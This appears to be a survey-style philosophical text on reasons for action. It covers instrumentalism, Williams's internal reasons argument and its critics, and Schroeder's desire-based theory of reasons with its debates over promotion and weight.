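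Instrumentalists can even criticise an ultimate end for getting in the way of other ends. If Amelia's hopeless wish for a healthy relationship takes up all her time, she has reason to get rid of it. The Atheist Ethicist post makes this point about Howard. His fear may give him more reason to avoid the needle than to accept it, but he also has strong reasons to get rid of the fear, perhaps through therapy, because it frustrates so many of his other desires.

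Korsgaard will object that Hubin has tacitly assumed a requirement to pursue what one really values. Hubin finds this puzzling at first, since instrumentalists of his kind believe precisely that people have reason to pursue what they value. But he grants that this principle is not about means. His view combines two claims, that reasons pass from ends to means and that they start from what a person values. He still has to answer the objection that no reason can pass from an end unless there is a reason for the end.

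Hubin answers with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A by-law may be valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute because a constitution does. Hans Kelsen thought the most basic law must be valid too, but could say only that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People in a society accept it, and being legally valid just means meeting the tests it sets. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which was the test of whether other things were a metre long, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct. Hubin thinks ultimate ends work the same way. The injections are advisable for Howard because they serve what he values, and what he values is simply a fact about him that needs no backing from reason.

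The analogy shows that Korsgaard's fifth step is not inevitable, but it also limits the authority of reasons in Hubin's sense. A legal requirement does not settle what to do, and Hubin accepts that his reasons don't either. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in this sense. So if Howard asks whether he should do what serves his values, Hubin can tell him only that the injections are advisable from the point of view of those values. People who ask for advice often want to know exactly that. But Korsgaard was trying to explain a requirement with more authority, and someone who thinks Howard is plainly making a mistake may feel that Hubin has changed the subject.

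In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay rejects the versions of the means-end requirement proposed by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard. He argues instead that each desire for an end creates its own demand for the means. Howard's desire to live calls for the injections, his fear calls for going home, and no further principle governs both. If this is right, Korsgaard's conclusion doesn't undermine Finlay's view, because she argued only that there could be no means-end requirement without principles about ends. But Finlay still has to explain people who seem to violate such a requirement, like the man singing on the windowsill. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Finlay among those who think means-end incoherence is impossible, which is hard to believe in that man's case.

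### The dilemma for Street

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that no reasons exist independently of anyone's point of view. On Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons are whatever follows from what they already value, so people with different values may have entirely different reasons. In 2012 Street argued against Kantian claims of the form "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". If such a claim means that agents have a reason to value their humanity whatever anyone thinks, it is the realism that Korsgaard rejects. If it only states part of what "agent" means, as "a parent must have a child" does for "parent", it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

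A Kantian can answer that Street overlooks the possibility that some means are necessary for pursuing any end at all. Someone who wants to play chess, study philosophy or start a family has to be alive to do it, and even someone who plans to kill himself has to be alive to carry out the plan. Street accepts that people make a mistake when they neglect the means to what they value. Every agent then has a reason to take the means that every end requires, whatever else she wants. Street must therefore either admit reasons that all agents share or reject the means-end requirement, on which her own theory relies.

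Street can probably accept these reasons easily. The man who plans to kill himself needs to stay alive only until he does it. If Howard cared about nothing beyond the coming week, he would have no such reason to prevent a death ten years away. How long each agent has reason to stay alive, and how strong that reason is, still depend on what the agent values, as Street would expect. A reason to preserve one's own life and abilities also falls well short of a reason to care about anyone else's.

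### From required ends to morality

Korsgaard has a good case against anyone who says that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means. Hubin, who defends instrumentalism, concedes that his theory includes a claim about where reasons begin. But Korsgaard has not shown that such a claim must direct everyone to some particular end. Her "heroic existentialist" chooses an end without thinking it was good beforehand, on the principle that he has reason to pursue whatever he chooses. This principle is about ends but rules none out, so Howard could adopt it and choose to avoid needles.

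Korsgaard's best answer is that the existentialist is giving himself a law, and that not just anything can be a law. According to Kant, a free will cannot take its law from outside itself, so it can follow only the form of law and must act on principles that could hold for all rational beings. But willing a principle universally may only mean treating the same facts as a reason whenever they recur. Villanelle could accept that anyone who wanted a person dead as much as she wants Eve dead would have a reason to kill that person. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued further that people who value anything must value their own humanity, since it is the source of their reasons. She acknowledged that a separate argument is needed to show that they have obligations to other people.

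Korsgaard has a strong motive for introducing morality early in her argument. If willing an end were enough to make it good, she would face the bootstrapping problem, as in G. A. Cohen's case of a Mafioso who sets himself to kill someone and thereby seems committed to the means. On Kong's reconstruction, Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso would have to will his principle as a law for everyone, would find that he could not, and would have to abandon the killing.

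Kong objects that this conflates two kinds of criticism that Kant kept apart. On her reading, hypothetical imperatives depend on causal knowledge and efficient action, while the moral law judges people's ends independently. The objection is convincing even if we set Kant aside. Korsgaard can say that the Mafioso should never have had his end. But if he keeps it and does not intend the means he knows are necessary, he is as incoherent as the Villanelle who will not pick up the cleaver. We can see this without deciding whether anyone could will murder as a law.

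## Williams on internal reasons

If reasons start from what a person values, as Hubin thinks, we need to know which attitudes can supply reasons and how far a person can reason from them. Bernard Williams gave the best-known answer in *Internal and external reasons*, the 1979 paper that contains the case of the man who mistakes petrol for gin. Williams noticed that "Owen has a reason to join the army" can mean two things. On what he called the internal interpretation, the sentence is false unless joining would serve some motive Owen has. On the external interpretation, it could be true whatever Owen's motives were. Williams argued that no claim about reasons is true on the external interpretation.

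### Repairing the simple model

On the simplest internal theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. Williams called this the "sub-Humean model" because people sometimes attribute it to Hume, whose views were more complicated. Williams kept the idea that people have a reason to do something only if it is connected with their motives, but he changed much of the rest.

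Williams held that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would help to satisfy it. In his example, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He also wants a gin and tonic, and that desire involves no mistake, but drinking from this bottle will not satisfy it. People can therefore be mistaken about their own reasons. They can also have reasons they do not know about, because they may be unaware of a fact that would move them if they learned it. Williams thought that such a fact had to bear fairly closely on what the person was doing. Otherwise we should say only that they would have a reason if they knew the fact.

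Williams also widened an agent's motivational set beyond desires in the ordinary sense to include loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. None of these has to be selfish. A man who would never say that he "desires" to visit his old teacher in hospital may still have a reason to go, because he is loyal to her.

Williams did not add people's needs to their motivational sets. Suppose a patient needs some medicine but says that he has no interest in his health. We may insist that he has a reason to take it, but perhaps only because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. Williams accepted that the patient has no reason to take the medicine if he really does not want to be well, his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and he could not reason his way out of it from anything else he cares about. Williams added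 that we can seldom know all this about anyone.

### What deliberation can add and remove

In a later paper, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, Williams restated his view that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have. How much this rules out depends on what such a route may include, and Williams interpreted that broadly.

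Williams thinks finding means is a small part of practical reasoning. In his view, you reason practically when you conclude that you have reason to take a train to the coast because it is the cheapest or most pleasant way to get there. Your other motives, such as thrift, help determine that conclusion. Merely discovering that the train goes to the coast is not yet practical reasoning.

A woman might want to finish some work, see her brother and have an entertaining evening. She may find that she can do all three if she works until six. If she can't do all three, she can ask which matters most to her. Williams denied that this requires her to measure them all in amounts of a single thing, such as pleasure. She also has to decide what would make the evening entertaining. If she settles on a concert, she has found what Williams called a constitutive solution, because going to the concert would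 be the entertaining evening, rather than a cause of it.

Deliberation can also change what people want. Suppose the same woman has planned for years to move to a remote village. One day she pictures an ordinary week there in February, with the dark lane and the long drive to buy milk, and finds that she no longer wants to go. She may have known these facts already but never imagined living with them. Imagination can also create a desire. After spending an afternoon with a friend who keeps bees, she might picture keeping them herself and come to want this for its own sake.

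Neither change comes from a discovery about means. She gives up the village, but not because it would get in the way of another end, and beekeeping does not serve an end she already had. Williams's view is therefore wider than the instrumentalist claim that all deliberation is about means. At the end of the 1979 paper he said that some notions of rationality are "not purely means-end", but that there is none on which an action can be rational for someone if the action is unrelated to their existing motivations.

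Williams's broad view of deliberation makes his theory less definite. He thought that rational thought shades into "inspiration and conversion". He considered this vagueness an advantage, since it is often unclear what reasons people have. But it also makes it hard to establish that anyone lacks a reason, because we can seldom be sure where a person's imagination might lead.

### Owen Wingrave

Williams took his main example from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave". Owen's relatives press him to join the army because all his male ancestors did and family pride requires it, but he hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist. They mean this externally, so they would not withdraw it if they learned that nothing in his motivational set could lead him to enlist by deliberation.

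Williams's argument against external reasons begins with the premise that if something is a reason, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did. If the family's military tradition is an external reason for Owen, it was already a reason when he had no inclination to enlist, and therefore could not by itself explain his enlisting. Williams suggested that a belief could connect the tradition with his action. If Owen came to believe that the tradition was a reason for him to enlist, he would probably be moved to do so. But he would then have a suitable motive, and we could say that he had an internal reason.

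The remaining question is what Owen would have come to believe. His relatives' speeches might stir him so much that he acquired both the belief and the motive, but a philosopher who defends external reasons also needs him to believe the claim because he is thinking about the matter correctly. Williams inferred that the claim must imply that Owen would be moved to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever his original motives. But Owen has no motive from which to deliberate towards enlisting, and if he had one, the reason would already have been internal.

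Williams concluded that external reason claims are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, for instance that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He described using such claims to suggest that Owen is irrational as "bluff".

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, objects to Williams's premise that only something that motivates the agent can explain an intentional action. The premise sounds obvious if "something that motivates" means whatever gets the agent to act. But Williams needs the phrase to mean a member of the agent's motivational set, and on that reading the premise looks false. One of her examples is a man who packs a lunch every evening and packs one tonight, although he knows he is going to a restaurant tomorrow. He does it intentionally, and habit explains why, but it serves none of his aims.

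This refutes the premise as Williams stated it, though he could restrict it to people who act for a reason, which the man with the sandwich is not doing. Cohon's other, more serious objection is that people who believe in external reasons think some considerations can explain an action without any member of the motivational set, so Williams cannot simply assume that none can.

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, finds a similar problem in the requirement that people be able to act for their reasons. If this means only that the consideration would move the person in some possible situation, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since brain surgery could make someone want to count blades of grass. If it means that the consideration would move them after sound deliberation from their present motives, the requirement just restates Williams's conclusion.

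### Two readings of the argument

Most commentators have read Williams as arguing roughly as follows, according to Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*:

1. The family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist only if believing in it could motivate him to enlist.
2. It could motivate him only if something in his motivational set could bring this about.
3. If the tradition is an external reason, nothing in his motivational set could bring this about.
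4. So there are no external reasons.

Finlay points out that both "could motivate" and "motivational set" are ambiguous here, and that the argument is weak however we understand them.

Suppose "could motivate" means "would motivate him if he were ideally rational". Nearly everyone accepts the first step on this reading, but the second is doubtful, because lacking some motive might be what makes Owen less than ideally rational. If his motivational set contains only desires and similar states, the second step is true only if rationality never requires anyone to have a desire they could not derive from those they already have, which Williams's opponents deny. If the set also includes mere dispositions to be moved, the second step is weaker, but someone unsure whether there are external reasons would still have no independent ground for accepting it.

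"Could motivate" might instead mean "would motivate him if he deliberated soundly", which for Williams requires true beliefs, valid thinking and a full use of imagination. The first step then needs a defence, since most people think that moral and prudential reasons do not depend on what such deliberation would motivate someone to do. If the set contains only desires and similar states, the second step also implies that a belief can never produce a motive without a suitable prior desire. Williams offered no evidence for this causal claim. If the set includes every disposition to be moved, the second step is trivially true, but the first step then amounts to denying that there are external reasons.

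Finlay thinks that Williams was arguing about the meaning of "reason". In 1963 Donald Davidson had proposed that the reasons that justify an action are a certain kind of explanation of it in terms of what the agent wants and believes. That cannot be quite right, because the man who drinks the petrol acts on his wants and beliefs but has no reason to drink. On Finlay's reading, Williams repaired the proposal by taking "a reason for you to act" to mean something that explains why you would be motivated to act *if you deliberated soundly*.

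On this account, the family tradition is a reason for Owen only if it explains why he would be moved to enlist after sound deliberation. His relatives say it is a reason whatever he is like. But what someone would be moved to do depends on what he is like, so Owen could never be entitled to believe them.

They might reply that every rational person is disposed to do what he believes he has reason to do, so Owen would be moved once he believed them. Williams thought this only postponed the problem, and Finlay's reading explains why. If being moved *after* accepting a claim could justify accepting it, Owen would be equally justified in believing that the colour of the barracks was a reason to enlist.

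Finlay's reading also makes sense of Williams's remark that an unconscious desire may explain what someone does without giving him a reason to do it. This is puzzling on the usual reading, on which Williams thought only that reasons must be able to motivate, since unconscious desires can motivate people. It is less puzzling if a reason has to be an explanation that the agent himself could find by deliberating.

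This reading makes the argument more coherent, but it also makes the argument depend on a definition that Williams's opponents can reject. Finlay himself doubts the definition. He suggests that a reason may explain why an action would be good in some respect, rather than why anyone would do it. Parfit, who thought that nobody could explain "counts in favour of" in other terms, would not have felt obliged to offer a definition.

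### Pure reason and conversion

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, separated two doubts about whether reason can guide action. The doubt about content is that reason alone cannot determine what people should do. The doubt about motivation is that, even if it could, it could not move them to act. She argued that the doubt about motivation always depends on the doubt about content. If pure practical reasoning showed that people ought to keep their promises, rational people would be moved by it, and their capacity to be moved would belong to their motivational sets. We therefore cannot start from a list of people's motives to decide what reason can establish.

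Williams accepted most of this. According to Finlay, he said that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard's paper, and even counted Kant among those who believe only in internal reasons. If proper use of their faculty of reason would lead every agent to be moved by a certain consideration, then that consideration is an internal reason for everyone. Williams did not think that anyone had shown this about morality, and he insisted that whoever builds moral constraints into the idea of a rational deliberator "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". His view therefore allows for reasons that everyone shares, provided that everyone could reach them by reasoning, but leaves open whether there are any.

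John McDowell objected in 1995 that people may come to see a reason without reasoning their way to it. Someone who hears only noise in a difficult kind of music may learn to hear more by going to concerts with a friend, and may then think it was worth hearing all along, though no argument from her earlier tastes would have convinced her of this. In McDowell's view, people may likewise come to see ethical reasons through upbringing or something like conversion, and deliberating correctly means deliberating as a virtuous person would.

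Williams conceded to McDowell that "irrational" had been the wrong word for what defenders of external reasons want to say about people like Owen. But he answered that a claim about someone's reasons should be about that person in particular, and not merely apply a general standard to him. This answer has some force, because a man with a bad temper may have good reason to walk out of a quarrel that a patient person would do better to stay and settle. We therefore cannot infer his reasons from what a virtuous person would do in his place.

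However, a defender of external reasons can agree that the man's temper affects what he has reason to do and still deny that his reasons depend on what he cares about. McDowell's objection seems to show that the lack of a deliberative route does not prove the lack of a reason, but it gives us no test for telling a conversion that improves someone's view from one that distorts it. A military school might convince Owen that family honour matters above everything, and he too would think afterwards that he had been blind.

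### The cruel husband

Owen is a convenient example for Williams because few readers think Owen's family are right. Williams later discussed a harder case, in which a man treats his wife badly and nothing in his motivational set would lead him, by sound deliberation, to treat her better. Williams held that we can call this man selfish or brutal, but we cannot say that he has a reason to change.

T. M. Scanlon replied in 1998 that these criticisms already concern reasons. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he fails to give his wife's feelings the weight they ought to have. If her feelings gave him no reason to do anything, it is hard to see what he would be missing. Parfit went further and accused Williams of overlooking the difference between what justifies an action and what explains it. This seems unfair, since Williams warned in the 1979 paper against treating internal reasons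 as only explanatory. Scanlon's reply is better, though Williams could answer that a person may lack something without failing to notice a reason, as someone with no sense of humour does. But we don't usually blame people for lacking a sense of humour.

Williams tried to explain why people go on telling such men that they have reasons. Miranda Fricker developed his suggestion in 2020, and Queloz (2024) describes how it works in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*. The claim may be untrue when someone makes it, but making it can help it become true. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, hearing what the speaker expects of him may get him to start caring about how he treats his wife, and then he will have the reason. This is a believable account of how we talk to people we hope to influence. It does not explain why we think a man who is beyond influence also has a reason. Those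 who think moral requirements apply whatever a person's ends will say that he does.

Kate Manne (2014) offered a new argument about such a man. She thinks that reasons are the considerations an ideal adviser would offer when reasoning *with* someone. If the adviser knew that a consideration could never get through to the husband, pressing it on him would be trying to manage him rather than reasoning with him. On her view, then, it is not a reason for him. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero answers that people also reason *about* others. Two friends might list the points for and against Bernie's going to a certain university without asking which of them would impress Bernie, and they would seem to be listing his reasons. He adds that a person whom propaganda has made unresponsive to evidence still has reason to believe what the evidence supports.

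The comparison with belief also counts against an argument that Julia Markovits published in the same year. She held that, apart from what the senses provide, people's reasons for belief depend on what they already believe, and that their reasons for action depend in the same way on what they already want. Brunero describes a doctor who never checks a patient's notes and prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Nothing the doctor believes points to the danger, but it is natural to say she had reason to believe the drug would do harm. We might excuse a careful doctor who could not have known about the allergy, but not one who knows about it and does not care.

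### Reasons that disappear when someone sees them

Some critics of Williams agree with him that a person's reasons depend on their motivational set. One of them, Sobel, thinks such a theory should drop the requirement that people be able to act for their reasons. Suppose people are glad to have tried a peculiar taste once but never want to try it again. Anyone who knew what it was like would advise a friend to try it. But this knowledge would not move the person who has it, because she has already tried the taste, and her friend lacks the knowledge. Sobel calls a reason like the friend's "fragile", because becoming well enough informed to appreciate it destroys it.

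His solution is to treat the informed version of a person as an adviser. Peter Railton and Michael Smith had proposed asking what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to do, rather than what that version would do itself. Your reasons would still come from your own motives, but they would no longer have to be able to move you.

Mark Schroeder's example of Nate makes the same point more simply. Nate loves surprise parties, but only when they surprise him. One is waiting in the living room, and he doesn't know about it. That seems to be a reason for him to go in, but if anyone told him about the party, the reason would be gone.

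Defenders of the link between reasons and deliberation can deny that Nate has a reason to go in. Kieran Setiya suggests that the party is merely a reason for Nate to be glad if he goes in. Hille Paakkunainen argues that if Nate had a decisive reason to go in, he could do what he ought to do only by accident, however wise and well informed he was. She finds this hard to believe. Brunero replies that Nate intuitively ought to go in, in the same sense that the man with the petrol ought not to drink, and that what people ought to do depends on their reasons for action, not on what they have reason to be glad about.

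Brunero seems right, and a point Williams himself made helps to answer Paakkunainen. Williams allowed that people sometimes act without knowing what the reason is, because someone they trust tells them there is one. A friend could say to Nate, "Go into the living room, you'll see why." If Nate went, it would not be by accident. Williams regarded such cases as secondary to those where people know their reason, but the cases show that a reason can guide someone who could not act on it directly.

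### What makes a route sound?

Lillehammer (2000) argues in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* that Williams's theory fails on its own terms, whether or not external reasons exist. He asks whether the standards for sound deliberation themselves depend on what the agent wants.

If a person's own principles determine what counts as sound deliberation, almost any way of deliberating might count as sound. Someone could adopt the principle of acting only on false beliefs, although following it would require true beliefs about which of their beliefs were false. We also can't say that deliberation is sound whenever it gets people what they want, because that returns us to the sub-Humean model, and because people can get what they want by reasoning badly.

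Lillehammer thinks that Williams is committed to external reasons if the standards for deliberation do not depend on what the agent wants. Deliberating is something people do, so if they should deliberate in certain ways regardless of what they want, they have reason to do certain things regardless of what they want.

This conclusion follows only if every standard for deliberation gives people a reason to meet it. Raz denies that coherence gives people such a reason, and Williams could deny that soundness does. Sound deliberation would then determine which reasons people have, but they might have no reason to deliberate, and someone fleeing a fire might have strong reasons not to.

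Williams also had to explain why sound deliberation requires having the facts right but not caring about other people or one's own future. He answered that every deliberating agent has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams gave no argument for this, though he demanded one from anybody who claimed that every agent has a general interest in being moral. Sobel adds that such an interest would not make true beliefs a condition of sound deliberation. Even if all rational people preferred great paintings to cheap copies, they would not have to deliberate in front of great paintings to deliberate soundly. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation requires true beliefs and not moral concern, but he thinks the defence of this view should not appeal to the agent's motives at all.

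Finlay suggests a better rationale. We tell people about their reasons to influence them, and it would be pointless to tell someone who is indifferent to morality what she would do if she cared about it. But nearly everyone who is trying to decide what to do wants to avoid mistakes of fact. This explains why talking about reasons in Williams's sense is useful, but this rationale will not persuade those who think some reasons hold even for people who would never listen.

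Lillehammer describes another case that forces a change in the theory. A man may be so unimaginative that he cannot picture how his actions affect others, and only therapy could change this. As he is, he cannot reach a motive to act differently through sound deliberation. Williams must therefore either say that the man has no reason to act differently or base the man's reasons on what he would want if he could imagine those effects. The second answer is more plausible, but it brings Williams close to the adviser theories that Sobel prefers.

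### Acting from a motive without thinking about it

Even if people's reasons depend on their motives, most people do not look inward to decide what to do. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not add "and I happen to want equality" before concluding that she should hear both sides of a dispute. If anything, adding it would suggest that she had misunderstood her own belief.

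Queloz draws on Williams's later work to argue that Williams was describing what has to be true of people for them to have reasons, not offering a test they should apply when they deliberate, as Scanlon and many others had thought. A motive can be expressed in someone's reasoning without being one of the things she reasons about, just as people need eyes to see but do not see their own eyes. Williams himself criticised what he called moral self-indulgence, as when someone who might have helped a friend out of generosity helps him in order to be a generous person.

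On this reading, Williams took what he later called the ethnographic stance, in which someone learns to think as the members of another culture do without adopting their reasons. We can also take this stance toward ourselves. The woman who believes in equal consideration can see that it gives her reasons only because of her dispositions, and still think only about other people and what they deserve when she decides what to do.

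This removes the worry that Williams's theory would make people self-absorbed. But the woman probably thinks that the cruel husband has a reason to consider his wife, and when she looks at him as an ethnographer would, she has to conclude that he has none. Queloz explains how she can move between the two points of view. But unless "reason" means something different in each, she is mistaken in one of them.

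## Theories that base all reasons on desires

Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. They are both invited to a party tonight. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away, presumably because they like different things.

Mark Schroeder built a theory of all reasons for action on this pair in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He thinks every other reason is explained in the same way as Ronnie's, a claim he calls a "parity thesis" in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010). Value-based theorists can agree with him about Ronnie but reject the parity thesis. They may hold, for instance, that Ronnie's love of dancing matters only because everyone has a reason to enjoy themselves.

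### The definition and its parts

According to Schroeder, a fact R is a reason for a person X to do an action A if and only if X desires something, p, and R helps to explain why X's doing A promotes p. In Ronnie's case, R is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, A is going there, and p is that he dances. The same fact explains why staying at home would help Bradley avoid dancing, which is what he desires. Unlike Williams, Schroeder does not require that people be able to act for their reasons, so Nate, in his example, can have a reason to walk in on his own surprise party.

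On this definition, Ronnie's desire is what Schroeder calls a background condition, something that must hold for the fact about the party to be a reason but is not part of the reason. He points out that people have to satisfy certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not part of the president. Many philosophers had assumed instead that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing *and* he likes to dance. If so, he would have to think about his own likings to deliberate well, which seems self-absorbed. Also, no two people could share a reason, because each person's reason would include a fact about that person.

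The definition also bears on Korsgaard's complaint that instrumentalists need a prior principle that people ought to pursue what they want. Schroeder denies that Ronnie has a more basic reason to satisfy his desires. On Schroeder's view, having a reason to do something consists in having a desire that doing it would promote, together with a fact that helps explain why it would.

Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, found a problem in the case that motivates Schroeder's theory. Suppose Ronnie, who wants to dance, has reached the dance floor. On this theory, his reason to dance must be a fact that explains why his dancing promotes his dancing. The only candidate seems to be that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances, which nobody would give as a reason. If Ronnie also wanted to have fun, the fact that dancing is fun could be his reason, but Bedke supposes that dancing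 is nearly all he cares about. It would be more natural to say that his reason is that he wants to dance, which is the answer Schroeder set out to avoid. The objection suggests that Schroeder has picked out the wrong facts as reasons, though it does not show that the theory is wrong about what Ronnie should do.

### What it takes to promote a desire

According to Schroeder, an action promotes p just in case it makes p more likely than it would be if the person did nothing:

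Pr(p, if X does A) > Pr(p, if X does nothing)

Suppose Ronnie has a 0.2 chance of dancing tonight if he does nothing, because friends might turn up with music, and a 0.5 chance if he sets off for the party. Setting off promotes his desire to dance because it raises his chance of dancing. An action that raised the chance only to 0.21 would also promote the desire, but taking a sleeping pill, which lowers the chance to 0.05, would not.

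To show why such small improvements should count, Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, imagines a driver who wants to be home by six and can take one of three routes, Timely, Compromise or Scenic. Timely will get her there by six but is ugly. Compromise is prettier and gives her an even chance. Scenic is as pretty as Compromise but will certainly make her late. She has some reason to take Compromise, because it is better than Scenic for getting home on time and equally pretty. She would still have some reason to take it if the chance were only one per cent. So there can be a reason to do something that is neither necessary for fulfilling a desire nor the best way of fulfilling it.

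The comparison with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is what the person needs to do. Suppose a butterfly has landed on a woman's hand and she wants it to stay, which it will if and only if she does nothing. Doing nothing guarantees that she gets what she wants. But it can't make this more likely than doing nothing does, so on Schroeder's account it doesn't promote her desire. Sharadin and Dellsén discuss such cases in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* and trace them to Jeffrey Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo.

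Finlay proposed in 2006 that we instead compare doing an action with not doing it. This gives the right answer about the butterfly, but it fails in another of Behrends and DiPaolo's cases. Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Pressing A or B is certain to fulfil her desire, and pressing C is certain not to. She presses A, and if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. Her chance of success was therefore 1 whether or not she pressed A, so on Finlay's account pressing A did not promote her desire, although it brought about what she wanted.

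Eden Lin thinks this verdict about Debbie is correct, and he compares the chance of success just before an action with the chance just after it. Sharadin and Dellsén answer with Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. The chance that he will train regularly is 0.88, that he will train sporadically 0.1, and that he will not train at all 0.02. His chances of finishing are 0.95, 0.2 and 0.001 respectively. Before he starts, his overall chance of finishing is

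(0.88 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.02 × 0.001) ≈ 0.856.

If he starts training sporadically, his chance of finishing drops to 0.2, so on Lin's account sporadic training does not promote his desire. Yet he is two hundred times more likely to finish if he trains sporadically than if he doesn't train at all.

Sharadin and Dellsén conclude that an action promotes a desire only relative to a particular alternative. Sporadic training promotes Bertie's desire compared with no training, but not compared with regular training. Pressing A promotes Debbie's desire compared with pressing C, but not compared with pressing B. They also replace the chance of fulfilment with "expected fit", which allows a desire to match the world better or worse. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance all evening. If going to the party gives him an even chance of dancing all evening (a fit of 1) or half of it (say, 0.5), the expected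 fit is 0.75.

Their account gives the best answers in these cases, but it implies that Schroeder's definition is incomplete. If promotion always involves a contrast, a desire explains why there is reason to do one thing rather than another, but the definition mentions no alternative. *Checking the Neighborhood*, an earlier paper in the same debate, replies to DiPaolo and Behrends. In 2024 Sharadin extended his work on promotion to artificial agents.

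### Too few reasons

Katie's need for help seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Likewise, if torturing children is wrong, Liz has a reason not to do it, even if she doesn't care about morality or about other people's approval or pain. A desire-based theory seems to imply that people like Liz lack these reasons.

Some philosophers have accepted this and revised their view of morality to fit. According to Schroeder, J. L. Mackie concludes that nothing is really wrong, and Gilbert Harman concludes that wrongness is relative to people with suitable desires. Foot held that moral norms apply to everyone but allowed that some people have no reason to comply with them.

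Schroeder tries to show that reasons can be based on desires and still be reasons for everyone. In his example, Susan wants a cup of coffee and also wants to talk about an idea she has had. There is coffee in the lounge, and philosophers gather where there is coffee. Each desire therefore makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, and she would still have this reason if she lost one of these desires. If some fact could provide a reason in this way given any desire at all, it would be a reason for everyone. Each person would have the reason because of some desire, but the reason would not depend on any particular desire.

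The suggestion depends on the relaxed account of promotion. It is enough for Schroeder that helping Katie makes it very slightly more likely that the man will get something he wants, even though it is not obvious that helping her would do anything for someone who wants only to collect stamps. In an example that McPherson discusses in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, Mary wants new shoes. Schroeder suggests that having true beliefs about any subject promotes this desire, because one mistake can lead to others and eventually leave her without the shoes.

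Even if this works, it seems to supply only weak reasons. People usually assume that a reason is stronger the more someone wants something and the more the action would help them get it, which Schroeder calls Proportionalism. If so, the stamp collector's reason to help Katie is weak, like the driver's reason to take Compromise when it gives her a one per cent chance, and his reason not to commit murder may be no stronger. So Schroeder rejects Proportionalism. He argues that weight is a normative matter, since a weightier reason is one that *ought* to count for more when people deliberate, and the strength of a desire doesn't settle that.

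Schroeder then has to explain what makes one reason weightier than another. He says that one set of reasons outweighs another if it is correct to give it more weight in deliberation. What is correct depends on further reasons, of a kind shared by everyone who is deliberating. This looks circular, because the further reasons for giving the first set more weight must themselves outweigh the further reasons against, and so on. Schroeder tries to stop the regress by starting from cases where only one side has any reasons, so that side wins.

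Nicholas Shackel examined this account in *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) and thought the success of the whole theory more or less depends on it. One of his objections is that the definition risks being vacuous. If nearly every action promotes some desire, there will nearly always be reasons on both sides, and we may never find a case where one side has none. Shackel thinks technical devices might help, though they would be hard to apply and to justify.

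Shackel's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that Schroeder's account cannot distinguish how weighty a reason is in general from how much weight it is correct to give it on a particular occasion. These can differ, as when a surgeon in the middle of an operation has a strong reason to repay a loan but would be wrong to give it any weight just then.

McPherson doubts Schroeder's argument even before the question of weight arises. If an action needs only *some chance* of leading to what a person wants in order to promote that desire, then scratching your ear could promote your desire to get home on time, and so could running in the opposite direction. False beliefs can help too. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen, but you falsely believe that Amy has them. If you also falsely believe that Amy is in the kitchen, you will go there and find your keys. So the argument that true beliefs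 promote Mary's desire for shoes seems to work just as well for false ones.

McPherson uses "explosion" for the result that every fact gives every person a reason to do everything. To avoid it, Schroeder needs an account on which Katie's need explains why helping her promotes anyone's desires, but not why harming her does. Appealing to his official definition of promotion helps with only one desire at a time. That definition is arguably stricter than McPherson's examples suggest, because an action has to make a desire more likely to be satisfied than if the person did nothing, and running away from home usually lowers the chance of getting there. But people have a great many desires, and harming Katie will probably make at least one of them slightly more likely to be satisfied.

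Even if explosion can be avoided, McPherson sees no reason to expect that the reasons everyone shares will be the moral ones. Promotion does not depend on what a desire is for, whereas moral requirements are very specific about what people should do. Schroeder suggests that it might be enough to find reasons shared by all possible human beings, or by the people around here. Finding reasons shared by all possible human beings is hardly any easier, and McPherson says that anyone willing to relativise reasons to a local group might as well relativise them to each person. *Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion, that the theory supports only a more modest kind of moral objectivity than Schroeder hoped.

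Sobel, who is sympathetic to desire-based theories, thinks that Schroeder's account of promotion commits Schroeder to much of Proportionalism. Suppose Ronnie's chance of dancing is 0.5 if he does nothing. He has no reason to do an action that would lower it to 0.49, because that would not promote his desire, but he has some reason, and therefore more reason, to do one that would raise it to 0.51. Whenever two actions would give him different chances, there is some starting chance between them at which he has a reason to do only the better one. Schroeder could reply that a different starting chance may reverse which action Ronnie has more reason to do. That is hard to believe, because the starting chance seems irrelevant to which action is the better way of getting to dance.

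### Too many reasons

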